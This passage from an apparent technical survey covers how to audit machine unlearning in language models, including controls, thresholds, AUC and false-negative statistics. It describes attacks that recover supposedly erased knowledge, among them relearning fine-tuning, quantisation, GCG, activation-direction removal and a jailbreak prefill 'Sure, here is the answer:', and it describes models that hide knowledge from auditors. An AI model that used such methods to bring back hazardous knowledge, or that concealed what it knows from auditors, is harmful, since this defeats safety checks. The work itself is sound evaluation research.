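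The formula is misleading when unlearning has pushed a model's score below that of a model that never learned the material. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 29.9% on the biology questions, about ten points lower than O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, although Zephyr is the more capable model. In an invented example, an unlearned model starts at 30% and its negative control at 40%, and both score 42% after the attack. The formula gives a recovery of 12 − 2 = 10 points, even though the final scores are equal. The extra gain probably comes from restoring ordinary biology knowledge that unlearning damaged. When the unlearned model starts below the control, the auditor should instead compare the scores after the attack, which here gives a difference of zero.

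Some audits measure relearning speed rather than scores. OpenUnlearning, by Dorna and colleagues, uses a ratio to compare the unlearned model's speed with that of the retrained reference.

### Setting the threshold

The auditor can now set the score that counts as a success:

1. Choose a false-positive rate, such as 5%.
2. Run the whole battery on the negative controls, with the same budget and the same tuning as in the real audit.
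3. Set the threshold at the score that only 5% of the controls exceed.
4. Measure detection power on the positive controls at that threshold.

The tuning matters because keeping the best of several runs raises a negative control's score too, as it probably did in Deeb and Roger's test on invented birthdays. The auditor should also set the false-positive rate for the whole set of attacks, not for each one. Ten independent attacks that each have a false-positive rate of 5% will together flag about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of the models that never had the knowledge.

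O'Brien and colleagues' scores on the 868 questions show how much the choice of threshold matters. Their filtered model scored 35.4%, and a threshold of 38.0% would flag a model with that level of knowledge only 5% of the time. An auditor without a negative control might assume that an ignorant model guesses and set the threshold at 27.4%, which would flag a pure guesser 5% of the time but the filtered model almost every time. The table below treats each answer as an independent draw and ignores differences between training runs. Accounting for those differences would widen the margins. The middle rows are for hypothetical models that score part of the way between the filtered and unfiltered models.

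| Share of the gap between filtered and unfiltered | Expected score | Flagged at 27.4% | Flagged at 38.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (filtered model) | 35.4% | nearly always | 5% |
| A quarter | 37.3% | nearly always | 32% |
| Half | 39.2% | nearly always | 75% |
| All (unfiltered model) | 43.0% | nearly always | over 99% |

The lower threshold gives a positive result for every model, including those without the knowledge. The higher one will miss many models that keep a quarter of the knowledge, but a success at that threshold is informative.

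The number of negative controls limits how low a false-positive rate the auditor can guarantee. If the auditor sets the threshold at the highest score among n controls, a new model without the knowledge has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it, because the new model is as likely as any of the controls to have the highest score of the n + 1. A rate of 5% therefore takes 19 controls, and a rate of 1% takes 99. With three controls, the auditor can't guarantee a rate below 25%. An auditor could use fewer controls by assuming a shape for the distribution of scores, but three scores are too few to check that assumption.

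### Thresholds that the right answer fails

Yang and Yeung first tried fixed thresholds, which they chose without looking at how a correct model behaves. An unlearned model had to pass the ranking test for leftover knowledge, have a loss of no more than 0.5 nats on the facts it was meant to keep, and pass a "round trip" test. In that test, they taught the model the forgotten facts again and measured how far its predictions on other text then differed from those of the planted model, again allowing at most 0.5 nats. A model that had lost only those facts should return to roughly where it started, whereas damage from unlearning should persist.

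Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models passed all three tests, but the retrained reference rarely passed all three either. When Yang and Yeung ran the same tests on it, it passed the ranking test in 43 of the 45 combinations of model and random seed, the test on kept facts in 11, the round trip in 7, and all three in 1. If an auditor treated every rejection as a sign of failed unlearning, the false-positive rate would be 98%.

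The thresholds were stricter than any model could be expected to meet. The planted model, which had learned the facts to keep and had not forgotten anything, failed the test on those facts in 41 cases, because models at this dose rarely get their loss much below 1 nat. It also failed the round trip in 31 cases, because any extra training moves a model somewhat. In every family, this drift grew with the number of steps. With only 15 steps, three of the five model families stayed under the limit, but OLMo-2 exceeded it at every length Yang and Yeung tried.

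Retraining noise is a further problem. In the median family, rebuilt copies of the reference differed by up to 0.93 nats, a factor of 2.5 in probability, on nine facts in ten. If an unlearned model had to match one particular reference more closely than that, many good retrainings would fail too.

They then reset the thresholds. An unlearned model now had to be about as good as the reference, or as the planted model on the facts to keep, within the retraining noise of its family. They also subtracted the drift that the round trip causes in any model. This time 38 of the 820 passed, in 15 of the 45 combinations. But 29 of the 38 were Qwen models, the family with the noisiest retraining and therefore the most lenient threshold. When they applied the tolerance of the least noisy family to every family, only 4 passed.

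Neither count is obviously right. A wide tolerance avoids rejecting correct models but lets more leftover knowledge go undetected, so noisy retraining reduces detection power. The tolerances are also uncertain because they come from only three retrainings per family.

### Facts a model can work out for itself

Retraining a model 19 times is infeasible for most audits. Yang and Yeung's ranking test avoids this by using facts the model was never taught as controls, instead of retrained models.

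This works only if a model trained on neither the forgotten facts nor the never-taught ones would have about the same loss on both, which isn't true on TOFU. The official retrained reference was never trained on the forgotten authors, yet its loss on their questions was between about 0.5 and 2 nats, because a model can infer much of an answer from the style of the others. Its loss on new questions that no model had been trained on was about 8 nats. Even at 2 nats, the reference gave the forgotten answers about 400 times the probability of the never-taught ones. By this standard, a model that had forgotten perfectly would look as though it remembered everything. The test rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs.

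Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the right one depends on how much of the forgotten material a model can infer, and the auditor can't see that. Yang and Yeung prove a version of this. Every unlearned model can have the same losses on the forgotten and never-taught facts in two situations, one where the kept data imply the forgotten facts and one where they don't. The correct threshold is lower in the first, but the auditor sees the same numbers in both and must give the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them. Under their assumptions, an auditor without the reference can choose correctly only if the reference's loss can be worked out from what the auditor sees.

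They do offer a way to tell whether the forgotten facts can be inferred. The auditor subtracts the planted model's loss on those facts from the reference's loss on them. A large difference means the facts can't be inferred, and a difference near zero means they can. Without a reference, the auditor can estimate the difference by putting the evidence for each fact into the prompt of the base model from before planting and using that model's loss in place of the reference's.

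Yang and Yeung checked the estimate on facts they had made inferable to five different degrees. It ranked the cases almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97), but it was off by 1.7 nats on average. That is nearly twice the typical retraining noise, so an auditor can use the estimate as a warning that the facts are inferable, but not to set the threshold.

Hazardous biology probably falls between invented names and TOFU. A model that knows general biology well can work out some of the answers, as the filtered models' score of 35.4% suggests, and others may be guessable from the wording of the options. The negative control for these questions has to be a model that knows general biology but not the hazardous material.

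An auditor who has such a model can also use it to choose the questions. The most useful questions are the ones that the original checkpoint answers reliably and the negative control doesn't. The auditor should then set the threshold with different controls, because a control will score artificially badly on questions picked for its mistakes, which would make the threshold too low.

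## Tests of audit measures on models with known contents

Several research groups have trained pools of positive and negative controls to test the scores that unlearning studies report. Most of these scores are audit measures rather than attacks. An audit measure is a number computed from a model's answers, probabilities or activations, such as how many words its answer shares with the correct one. An attack needs a measure too, because after changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model, the auditor still has to decide whether the knowledge has come back. Even a good attack won't help if the measure can't distinguish a model with the knowledge from one without it.

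### The OpenUnlearning pools

Dorna and colleagues trained 60 versions of Llama-3.2 1B, a small open model, on TOFU's invented authors. All 60 were trained on the retain set, which covers 90% of the authors. The 30 positives were also trained on the 400 questions and answers about the remaining authors, in one of three formats: the original wording, a reworded version, or Wikipedia-style biographies. The 30 negatives were never trained on the true answers. Their training data was the retain set alone, the retain set plus the 400 questions with wrong answers, or the retain set plus biographies of real celebrities. For each of these six datasets, the researchers used five learning rates and saved checkpoints after 5 and 10 epochs, which gave ten models.

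The wrong answers and the celebrity biographies help identify measures that respond to style. A model that has learned that an author was born in Lima, when the true answer is Seoul, will write nearly the right sentence. ROUGE, which scores the overlap in words between the model's answer and the true one, will give that sentence a high score even though the city is wrong.

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 measures on these pools, including ROUGE and the following:

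- Truth Ratio compares the probability the model gives to a correct answer with the probability it gives to a similar wrong one. It is p(correct) ÷ (p(correct) + p(wrong)), so a model with no preference scores 0.5.
- Extraction Strength measures how little of the true answer the auditor has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If the model needs the first three tokens of ten, it scores 0.7.
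- Paraphrased Probability is the probability the model gives to a reworded version of the true answer.

They summarised each measure by its AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. A useless measure has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. With 30 positives and 30 negatives there are 900 pairs, so ROUGE's AUC of 0.79 means the positive scored higher in about 711 of them. Truth Ratio did best with 0.95, Extraction Strength got 0.92, and Paraphrased Probability was last with 0.71.

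Even if all 60 models were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.12 either way on an AUC of 0.79 and about 0.06 on an AUC of 0.95. The actual margins are probably wider, because each training run supplied two checkpoints, leaving only 15 separate runs on each side. The gap between Truth Ratio and ROUGE is probably real, since both were tested on the same models, but the gap between Truth Ratio and Extraction Strength may not be.

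### Why a high AUC can go with low detection power

The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no auditor would use. An auditor has to pick one threshold, and if the false-positive rate must stay at 5%, detection power can be far lower than one would expect from the AUC.

Suppose that the scores of both pools follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the positives' average is d standard deviations higher. Then

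AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2), and detection power at 5% = Φ(d − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ROUGE, an AUC of 0.79 gives d = 1.14 and a detection power of Φ(−0.50), or 31%.

| AUC | Detection power at a 5% false-positive rate | Detection power at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (Paraphrased Probability) | 19% | 6% |
| 0.79 (ROUGE) | 31% | 12% |
| 0.92 (Extraction Strength) | 63% | 37% |
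| 0.95 (Truth Ratio) | 75% | 50% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 72% |

A null result is strong evidence of absence only if detection power is above 90.5% at a 5% false-positive rate. Under the same assumptions, that requires an AUC of about 0.98, which none of the 12 measures reached.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal normal distributions. If 58% of the positives score above every negative and the other 42% are distributed like the negatives, the AUC is 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79, and the detection power at a 5% false-positive rate is 60%. If instead 58% of the negatives score below every positive and the other 42% are distributed like the positives, the AUC is again 0.79, but the detection power is only 12% because the threshold must be set high in the positives' range. An auditor who has the scores should therefore count the positives above the chosen threshold instead of using the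 AUC.

For each measure, Dorna and colleagues chose the threshold that classified the most models correctly, which treats a missed positive and a false alarm as equally bad. If scores were normally distributed with an AUC of 0.79, this threshold would catch 72% of the positives and flag 28% of the negatives. A stricter threshold is hard to set with only 30 negatives. Setting it at the highest negative score gives a false-positive rate of about 3%, and setting it at the second highest gives about 6%.

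### Relearning and quantisation

The two pools show whether a measure can distinguish models that have a piece of knowledge from models that lack it. To test whether unlearning can make a measure give a wrong result, Dorna and colleagues took roughly 400 models unlearned by eight different methods. They dropped models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness and, for each measure, kept only those with a null result. They then changed these models in two ways and checked whether the measure's score rose.

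The first change was relearning. They fine-tuned each unlearned model for one epoch on all 400 forget questions. Since this teaches the answers directly, any model's score should rise, including that of the retrained reference, which had never seen them. The comparison is between the two rises:

relearning score = (rise in the retrained reference's score) ÷ (rise in the unlearned model's score), capped at 1.

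If the reference rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and the unlearned model from 0.20 to 0.45, the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4. The unlearned model learned the facts 2.5 times as fast as a model learning them for the first time, so it probably still contained some that the measure had missed.

The second change was quantisation, which rounds each of a model's weights to a few bits (here four) to save memory. Rounding adds no knowledge, but if unlearning moved the weights only slightly, it may undo that shift and bring the knowledge back. Dorna and colleagues used models unlearned at their lowest learning rate, where this happens most. The quantisation score is the measure's value before rounding divided by its value after, again capped at 1.

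| Measure | AUC | Quantisation score | Relearning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrased Probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

LOSS is a simple membership inference test, which takes a low loss on a text as a sign that the model trained on it.

How well a measure separated the pools was almost unrelated to how well it held up under relearning, with a rank correlation of about −0.16 across all 12 measures. Truth Ratio had the highest AUC and one of the lowest relearning scores, and Paraphrased Probability showed the opposite pattern. This is probably because the positives in the pools had never been through unlearning and showed their knowledge in their answers, whereas the models in the stress tests had been trained to answer as if they lacked it.

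Dorna and colleagues point out that a measure can have a high relearning score and still be useless, since one that always returned the same number would be perfectly stable. They therefore combine each measure's scores using harmonic means, which penalize a low score on any one of them. Extraction Strength ranks first with 0.85 and Truth Ratio third with 0.73.

A low relearning score can also have more than one cause. An unlearned model may improve quickly because fine-tuning repairs damage, particularly if the model started below the reference. The measures were also tested on different sets of models, because each was tested only on the models it had cleared. A measure that clears only the most thoroughly unlearned models therefore gets an easier test than one that clears nearly all of them.

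### A measure based on activations

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, proposed a measure that looks inside the model. They call it the Unlearning Depth Score, or UDS. It relies on activation patching, which means replacing some of a model's internal activations with those from another run and seeing what changes. The auditor needs the original checkpoint, the unlearned model and the retrained reference:

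1. Give the original checkpoint a question followed by its true answer, and record the probability it assigns to the key words, such as a name or a book title.
2. At one layer, replace its activations at the positions where it predicts those words with the reference's activations for the same text. Record how far the log-probability falls. A large fall means that this layer carries knowledge the reference lacks.
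3. Repeat step 2 with the unlearned model's activations in place of the reference's.
4. Divide the fall in step 3 by the fall in step 2, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.
5. Do this for every layer where the fall in step 2 was above 0.05, and average the ratios, giving more weight to layers with a larger fall.

A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations are as unhelpful as those of a model that never learned the fact, and 0 means that the knowledge is intact.

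In one example the answer was "historical fiction", and the unlearning method had trained the model to prefer "I don't know" answers. At layer 13, the log-probability fell by 1.30 with the reference's activations and by only 0.30 with the unlearned model's, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.21, so most of the knowledge was still there. The Logit Lens, which reads the activations as if they were the final output, gave 0.80 on the same scale, suggesting that most of it was gone. Unlearning had apparently changed how the activations encode the answer, so that the original model's later layers could still use them but the Logit Lens could not.

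Lee and colleagues compared UDS with 19 other measures on pools of the same design, again with Llama-3.2 1B, and on 150 models unlearned with eight methods. UDS had the highest AUC, 0.971, which would mean a detection power of about 85% at a 5% false-positive rate if the scores were normally distributed. Its relearning score of 0.900 matched Paraphrased Probability's (0.899) and was far better than Truth Ratio's (0.234). No other measure did as well on both AUC and relearning.

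They also changed the stress tests. The older formulas penalise a measure only when its score rises too much. Quantisation can make a model write worse, so ROUGE may fall for reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge, and the old formula counts the fall as perfect stability. The new formulas penalise movement in either direction:

quantisation score = 1 − |after − before| ÷ (after + before)

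relearning score = 1 − |U − R| ÷ (|U| + |R|),

where U and R are the changes in the unlearned model and the reference. (Dorna and colleagues print their quantisation formula with after divided by before, which would reward the very rise they want to penalise. Lee and colleagues give it the other way up.)

The new formula can't fully explain why LOSS's quantisation score rose from 0.48 to 0.935 between the two studies. A score of 0.48 under the old formula corresponds to at most 0.65 under the new one, so the unlearned models must also have reacted differently to rounding. A stress-test score therefore depends on the particular unlearned models tested as well as on the measure.

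Lee and colleagues also ran UDS on TOFU's reference models, which hold a known share of the knowledge because they were trained without 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. These models never saw 10%, 50% and 100% of the 400 forget questions, respectively. At 1 billion parameters they scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, where the last score is 1 by definition because that model is the reference. At 8 billion parameters the first two scores were 0.10 and 0.46. These models avoid the circularity of partially unlearned controls, since the share they know is established from their training data and not by an attack. However, they represent only one kind of partial knowledge, in which the model knows some authors fully and others not at all.

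A UDS of 0.77 best separated the pool of models with all of the knowledge from the pool with none of it, and Lee and colleagues suggest it as a threshold for calling a model erased. But if the score tracks the share of missing facts as closely as it did here, a model that still knows a fifth of the facts would score about 0.8 and pass.

Lee and colleagues also report UDS for the best configuration of each of the eight unlearning methods. Only AltPO (0.816) and UNDIAL (0.871) exceed 0.77. But UNDIAL, which trains a model to lower its confidence in the forget answers, scored only 0.091 on a scale where 1 means that membership inference attacks give the same results on the unlearned model as on the retrained reference. The attack scores can differ from the reference's in either direction, so this doesn't prove that UNDIAL left the knowledge in place. Still, an auditor using only UDS would have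 reached the opposite conclusion from one using only the membership inference measure.

UDS is hard to use on a commercial model because nobody has the retrained reference. Lee and colleagues tried leaving out step 2 and averaging the falls from step 3. This ranked the 150 models in almost the same order as the full method (rank correlation 0.994). The shortcut loses the scale, so an auditor could say that one unlearned model has forgotten more than another, but not that either has forgotten enough.

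### Models that take images

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, applied the approach to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. They used the MLLMU benchmark, in which a model learns personal profiles with pictures. As in Dorna and colleagues' design, three of the six training datasets include the true facts. Training on each dataset at five learning rates gives 15 models per pool.

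The tests covered 13 measures. The KS-Test, which compares the distribution of an unlearned model's Truth Ratios with that of the retrained reference, had the highest AUC, 0.991. BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words, had an AUC of 0.910 but ranked first overall because it was also stable under relearning (0.988) and quantisation (0.998). Fill-in-the-blank questions had an AUC of 0.626. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a detection power of 12% at a 5% false-positive rate.

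| AUC of the measure | Dorna and colleagues, text | Lee and colleagues, text | Chen and colleagues, images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.814 |
| LOSS | 0.93 | 0.902 | 0.813 |
| Probability of the true answer | 0.82 | 0.816 | 0.924 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.722 | 0.870 |

The two text studies roughly agree, but the measures rank differently on images. Truth Ratio falls from first of these four to third, and ROUGE rises from last to second. An auditor can't assume that a measure's AUC in one setting holds in another.

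Chen and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods includes a positive control, which was fine-tuned on the profiles, and a negative control, which learned only those in the retain set. On the forget set, the positive control answered 13.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions correctly and the negative control 12.5%. On classification questions, they scored 38.8% and 36.7%. On held-out questions about the same targets, the negative control did better, with 40.4% against 27.4%. Judged by these questions, the positive control seems to have hardly more of the knowledge than the negative control. It had learned something, though, since it gave the true answers about twice the probability (0.50 against 0.25).

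The two models also scored about the same after the attacks. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting on a scale from 0 to 1 after each attack, where 1 means that the model revealed nothing. After relearning, the fine-tuned model scored 0.759 and the reference 0.760. After quantisation, they scored 0.752 and 0.768. Linear probes on two of the layers found almost nothing in either model, with scores between 0.984 and 0.996. Failing to find knowledge by probing an unlearned model therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because probing also failed on the fine-tuned model, which had not been unlearned.

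Chen and colleagues' measure of forgetting shows the same weakness. The fine-tuned model got 0.687 and the reference 0.696, so a perfect unlearning method could gain only about 0.01. Gradient ascent got 0.774, but it had destroyed the model, which scored 0% on six of seven benchmarks of general ability. That model also had the best robustness score, because a model that can't answer anything can't reveal what it was supposed to forget.

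The high relearning scores of some measures may be less impressive than they look, because there was so little knowledge to bring back. A measure that hardly changes in either model will appear stable. This is compatible with the high AUCs, since the AUC depends only on which model scores higher, not by how much.

### A score that correlates with attack success

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare their measure with the results of attacks. They observe that a simple classifier can often tell from an unlearned model's activations whether a text belongs to the forget set. To find out how much of this information survived unlearning, they train one classifier on the original model's activations and another on the unlearned model's, and require the two to make the same predictions. They use the classifiers' performance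 under that constraint to estimate the information that both models share, which Goel and colleagues call residual knowledge.

One measure is how many bits of information a classifier extracts about whether a text is from the forget set. The maximum is one bit when half of the texts are from the forget set. A classifier that is equally confident about every text extracts 0.41 bits if it is right 86% of the time, and 0.08 bits if it is right 67% of the time.

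On TOFU, with Llama (8 billion parameters), Gemma (9 billion) and Qwen (7 billion), residual knowledge after unlearning ranged from 0.07 to 0.45 bits. Gradient ascent left the most in every family and RMU the least. The retrained models, which serve as negative controls, had 0.002 to 0.003 bits, so even the best unlearned model had more than 20 times as much. Forget Quality, a common TOFU score that compares a model's answers with the retrained reference's, did not detect some of these differences. On Gemma, NPO and a later variant called SimNPO both scored 0.73, but NPO left 0.23 bits and SimNPO 0.13.

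Goel and colleagues then ran two of Łucki and colleagues' attacks, fine-tuning on a few harmless examples and removing the direction that unlearning adds to the activations. Across models, datasets and unlearning methods, the correlation between residual knowledge and attack success was 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing the direction. The corresponding correlations for Min-K%++, a strong membership inference test, were 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44.

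Goel and colleagues describe these figures as both correlations and regression coefficients. If they are ordinary correlations, residual knowledge accounts for 36% to 50% of the variation in how well fine-tuning worked, and for 20% to 31% with the other attack. That is useful for deciding which models to attack first, but it leaves at least half of the variation unexplained, so a low score can't replace running the attack.

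RMU had the lowest residual knowledge in all three families, but in Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birthdays it was the only method after which the relearning attack still recovered most of the facts. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the models and facts were different. RMU may scramble the final layer, which Goel and colleagues' classifiers use, and leave the facts intact elsewhere, in which case the classifiers would miss them.

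The estimate is also a lower bound. Goel and colleagues consider this a strength because a high score is enough to fail a model, but it is a weakness for an auditor with a null result, since a low score may only mean that the classifiers were too simple. The classifiers also detect membership, not whether the model can answer questions about the text.

### Open positives and untested attacks

All four studies tested models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on invented facts learned by fine-tuning. Fine-tuned facts may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, and a measure that works on them may do worse on hazardous biology, where the negative controls also contain a good deal of knowledge about the subject.

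The AUCs are probably also too high because the positives in the pools don't suppress the facts they hold. Yang and Yeung's screen did far worse on models that suppressed the facts than on models that didn't. The stress tests do use models that might be suppressing knowledge, but nobody knows how much each one still holds. A fast rise after relearning is evidence of leftover knowledge, but it can't serve as an independent label for testing the relearning attack.

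The studies tested 12, 20 and 13 measures on their pools, but hardly any of these were attacks. One exception is Jailbreak ROUGE, in which the auditor starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:" and then computes ROUGE as usual. This raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.83 in Dorna and colleagues' pools, and from 0.722 to 0.757 in Lee and colleagues'. If the scores are normally distributed, the first gain would raise detection power at a 5% false-positive rate from 31% to 38%.

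Dorna and colleagues did not treat relearning and quantisation as measures in their own right because both need access to the weights and extra computation. They consider these attacks better suited to a final audit before release than to routine use during development. But a false null does the most harm in the final audit, so the detection power of these attacks matters more than that of the routine measures. Dorna and colleagues also dropped probing from their overall ranking because nearly every measure got a perfect score under it, so it could not distinguish good measures from bad.

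Dorna and colleagues have released more than 450 checkpoints, including the two pools, and say an experiment with the 1-billion-parameter model takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, a relearning attack on all 60 models in the pools would take about 15 hours on one GPU. The attack would have to fine-tune on some of the forget authors and test on the others, as in Deeb and Roger's test. The auditor would also first have to keep the positives from stating the facts, for instance with a password lock or by unlearning only the layers that never learned them. Otherwise the attack would succeed on models that would have answered without it.

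## Calculating and reporting the false-negative rate

Running an attack battery on a set of positive controls gives a count, such as 45 detections in 45 models. The false-negative rate calculated from that count depends heavily on what the auditor treats as one trial.

### The unit is the model

The false-negative rate is a share of models, so each trial should be a model. It is tempting to count questions instead, because there are so many more of them. Suppose an auditor has 20 control models that hide what they know, and asks each one 100 questions after the attack. The attack fully unlocks 16 of the models and does nothing to the other four, so it recovers 1,600 of the 2,000 answers. (These numbers are invented.)

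Each model should count as one trial, because once we know that the attack failed to unlock a model, we know how all 100 of its questions will turn out. Asking another 100 wouldn't help us estimate how the attack would do on a new model. The attack missed 4 of 20 models, so the estimated miss rate is 20% and, with 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than 40%. Treating every answer as a separate trial gives the same estimate but an upper limit of 21.5%, which is too low.

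The same goes for repeating an attack with different random seeds. Ten runs of GCG on one model show how reliable GCG is on that model. If the audit counts a success whenever at least one of the ten runs works, they count as a single trial with a larger budget.

Models can also be related to each other. For example, Yang and Yeung's 45 combinations cover only nine architectures from five families. If an attack that works on one seed of an architecture always works on the others, the 45 models provide no more evidence than nine independent models would.

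### When the battery detects every control

When a battery detects all of its controls, its estimated false-negative rate is zero, which is not credible. The auditor can instead calculate the highest rate consistent with the result.

If the true false-negative rate is β, the battery detects any one control with probability 1 − β, and it detects n independent controls in a row with probability (1 − β)ⁿ. The upper bound is the β at which such a clean sweep would happen only 5% of the time:

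(1 − β)ⁿ = 0.05, and so β = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true false-negative rate were above this bound, the attack would find the knowledge in all n positive controls less than one time in twenty. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

With 45 detections in 45 controls, the upper bound on the false-negative rate is 6.4%. If only the nine architectures count as independent, the bound is 28.3%, and if only the five families do, it is 45%. Yang and Yeung give the first two figures for a different result in the same study, where their selection procedure did not choose a model produced by a suppression method in any of the 45 combinations. The arithmetic is the same for 45 detections.

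The truth probably lies between 6.4% and 28.3%, because seeds of one architecture are related but not identical. Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for this. If the outcomes within a group of m models have a correlation of ρ, then n models are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the 45 models are worth 15, and the bound is 18%. Few auditors will have enough data to estimate ρ well, so it is safer to report the bound for both extremes.

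The right grouping also depends on the claim. An auditor who wants a rate for one architecture can train many copies of it and count each copy separately. For a rate that also covers untested architectures, the auditor needs to test many different ones.

### When it misses some

If the battery misses x of n controls, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson upper limit, which is the β at which x or fewer misses would happen only 5% of the time:

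P(X ≤ x) = 0.05, where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability β.

Any statistics package can solve this equation for β numerically. The matching lower limit is the rate at which x or more misses would happen 5% of the time. Yang and Yeung's full battery missed 12 of 45 suppressed models, which gives an estimate of 27%, with limits of 16% and 40%.

| Control and test | Missed | Estimated false-negative rate | Upper limit |
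|---|---|---|---|
| Planted model, single screen | 0 of 45 | 0% | 6.4% |
| Router, single screen | 10 of 45 | 22% | 35% |
| Suppressed answers, single screen | 28 of 45 | 62% | 74% |
| Suppressed answers, full battery | 12 of 45 | 27% | 39.6% |

These limits treat the 45 models as independent, but most of the 12 misses came from two families, which suggests the models were not. Yang and Yeung, who report the last limit, say it describes their 45 cases and guarantees nothing about future models.

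Before building any controls, the auditor can calculate how many a claim requires. The table shows the number needed to keep the 95% upper limit on the false-negative rate at or below each value.

| False-negative rate to rule out | Controls needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

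Demonstrating the 90.5% detection power that makes a null result strong evidence, at a false-positive rate of 5%, takes 31 controls without a miss.

But the smallest number in each row is a risky choice. A battery whose true power is 95% has only a 23% chance of detecting all 29 controls, so an auditor who uses 29 controls will usually fail to show that the battery is good. At a true power of 98%, the chance of passing is 56% with 29 controls and no misses allowed, and 88% with 61 controls and up to two misses allowed.

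The auditor has to choose the number of controls in advance. An auditor who starts with 29, adds 17 after a miss and adds 15 more after another miss gets several chances to pass, so the limit no longer has 95% confidence. The limit also loses its 95% confidence if the auditor drops a control after seeing that the battery missed it.

### Measuring the battery whole

An audit usually runs several attacks, and multiplying their separate false-negative rates gives the combined rate only if their misses are independent. In that case, two attacks with 80% power each would both miss a given model with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so their combined power would be 96%. If they miss the same models, their combined power is still 80%.

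Most pairs of attacks will fall in between. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both attacks miss the same 12% of models, and the battery's power is 88%. A battery reported to have 96% power would then have three times the false-negative rate its auditor expects.

There is good reason to expect overlap. After RMU, both the Logit Lens and ordinary GCG failed on Zephyr-7B, probably because RMU scrambles the activations that both depend on. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact numbers for another case. It tests unlearning in AI agents, which are models that can reason in steps, call tools and search a database. It checks six places where a secret might appear, including the agent's reasoning, its tool results and its final answer, and counts a leak if the secret appears in any of them. With personal details in a database and no unlearning applied, Llama-3.1-8B leaked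 them in tool results on 85.5% of queries and in final answers on 83.2%. If the two were independent, 97.6% of queries would have leaked in at least one of these places. The actual combined rate was 85.5%, so checking the answers found no leaks beyond those in the tool results, which makes sense because the agent gets its answer from the tool.

(These are places to look in one agent, and the rates are per query, so they say nothing about detection power across models. The arithmetic of overlap is the same.)

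Different attacks can miss different models. According to a study cited in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), different membership inference attacks, and even repeated runs of the same one, flag largely different sets of training records. A weak attack can therefore be worth adding to a battery. Suppose the strongest attack has 80% power and another has only 30%, but the weaker one finds half of the models that the strongest misses. Together they reach 90% power, whereas a second 80% attack that missed the same models as the first would add nothing.

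An auditor can only measure the false-negative rate of several attacks combined by running every attack on every control and counting the models that at least one attack detects. This takes no more computing than measuring each attack separately, as long as the auditor uses the same controls for all of them and records which attacks detected which models.

### Controls that nobody has tuned on

Attacks have settings, such as the learning rate, the number of steps and the wording of the prompt. An auditor who tries several settings on the controls and keeps the best will overestimate the attack's power, because some settings do well by luck.

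Suppose ten versions of an attack all have a true power of 60%, and the auditor tries each on the same 20 controls. The best of the ten will detect about 76% of them on average. The auditor would report a false-negative rate of 24% when the true rate is 40%. (This assumes that the ten versions succeed and fail independently. If they are similar, the error is smaller.)

The remedy is to set some controls aside before any tuning starts and use them once, at the end. With 60 controls, an auditor might tune on 20 and set aside 40. If the battery then detects all 40, the upper bound on the false-negative rate is 7.2%, compared with 4.9% if all 60 could count. Related models should stay in the same group, because a model that shares its weights with one used for tuning provides little independent evidence.

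Yang and Yeung sealed the wordings of their questions in this way. They also fixed their acceptance rules before running the analysis, and they plan to publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed questions, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. Once the questions are released, outsiders can use the hash to check that nobody has changed them since it was published. The models were not sealed in the same sense, since the panel used the same 45 combinations as the rest of the study.

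The organisers of the first NeurIPS competition on unlearning, held in 2023, worried that contestants would tune their methods to the test. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers kept the attacks secret during the contest and scored the final entries on a fresh split of the data. But the thresholds for each attack were chosen on the same models used to score it, which makes an attack look stronger than it is. When the organisers varied this part of the procedure, the ranking of the leading methods stayed the same.

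### Tests that could never succeed

A false-negative rate can also be 100% by design, as it was for the ranking test with four forgotten and four never-taught facts. Yang and Yeung turn that failure into a general condition. With m forgotten facts and n never-taught ones, the smallest p-value the test can produce is 1/C(m+n, m), where C(m+n, m) is the number of ways the forgotten facts can fall among the m + n places in the ranking. When an auditor tests K models at once with an overall error rate of α, the correction for multiple tests requires a p-value of at most α/K. The test can therefore flag a model only if

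C(m+n, m) ≥ K/α.

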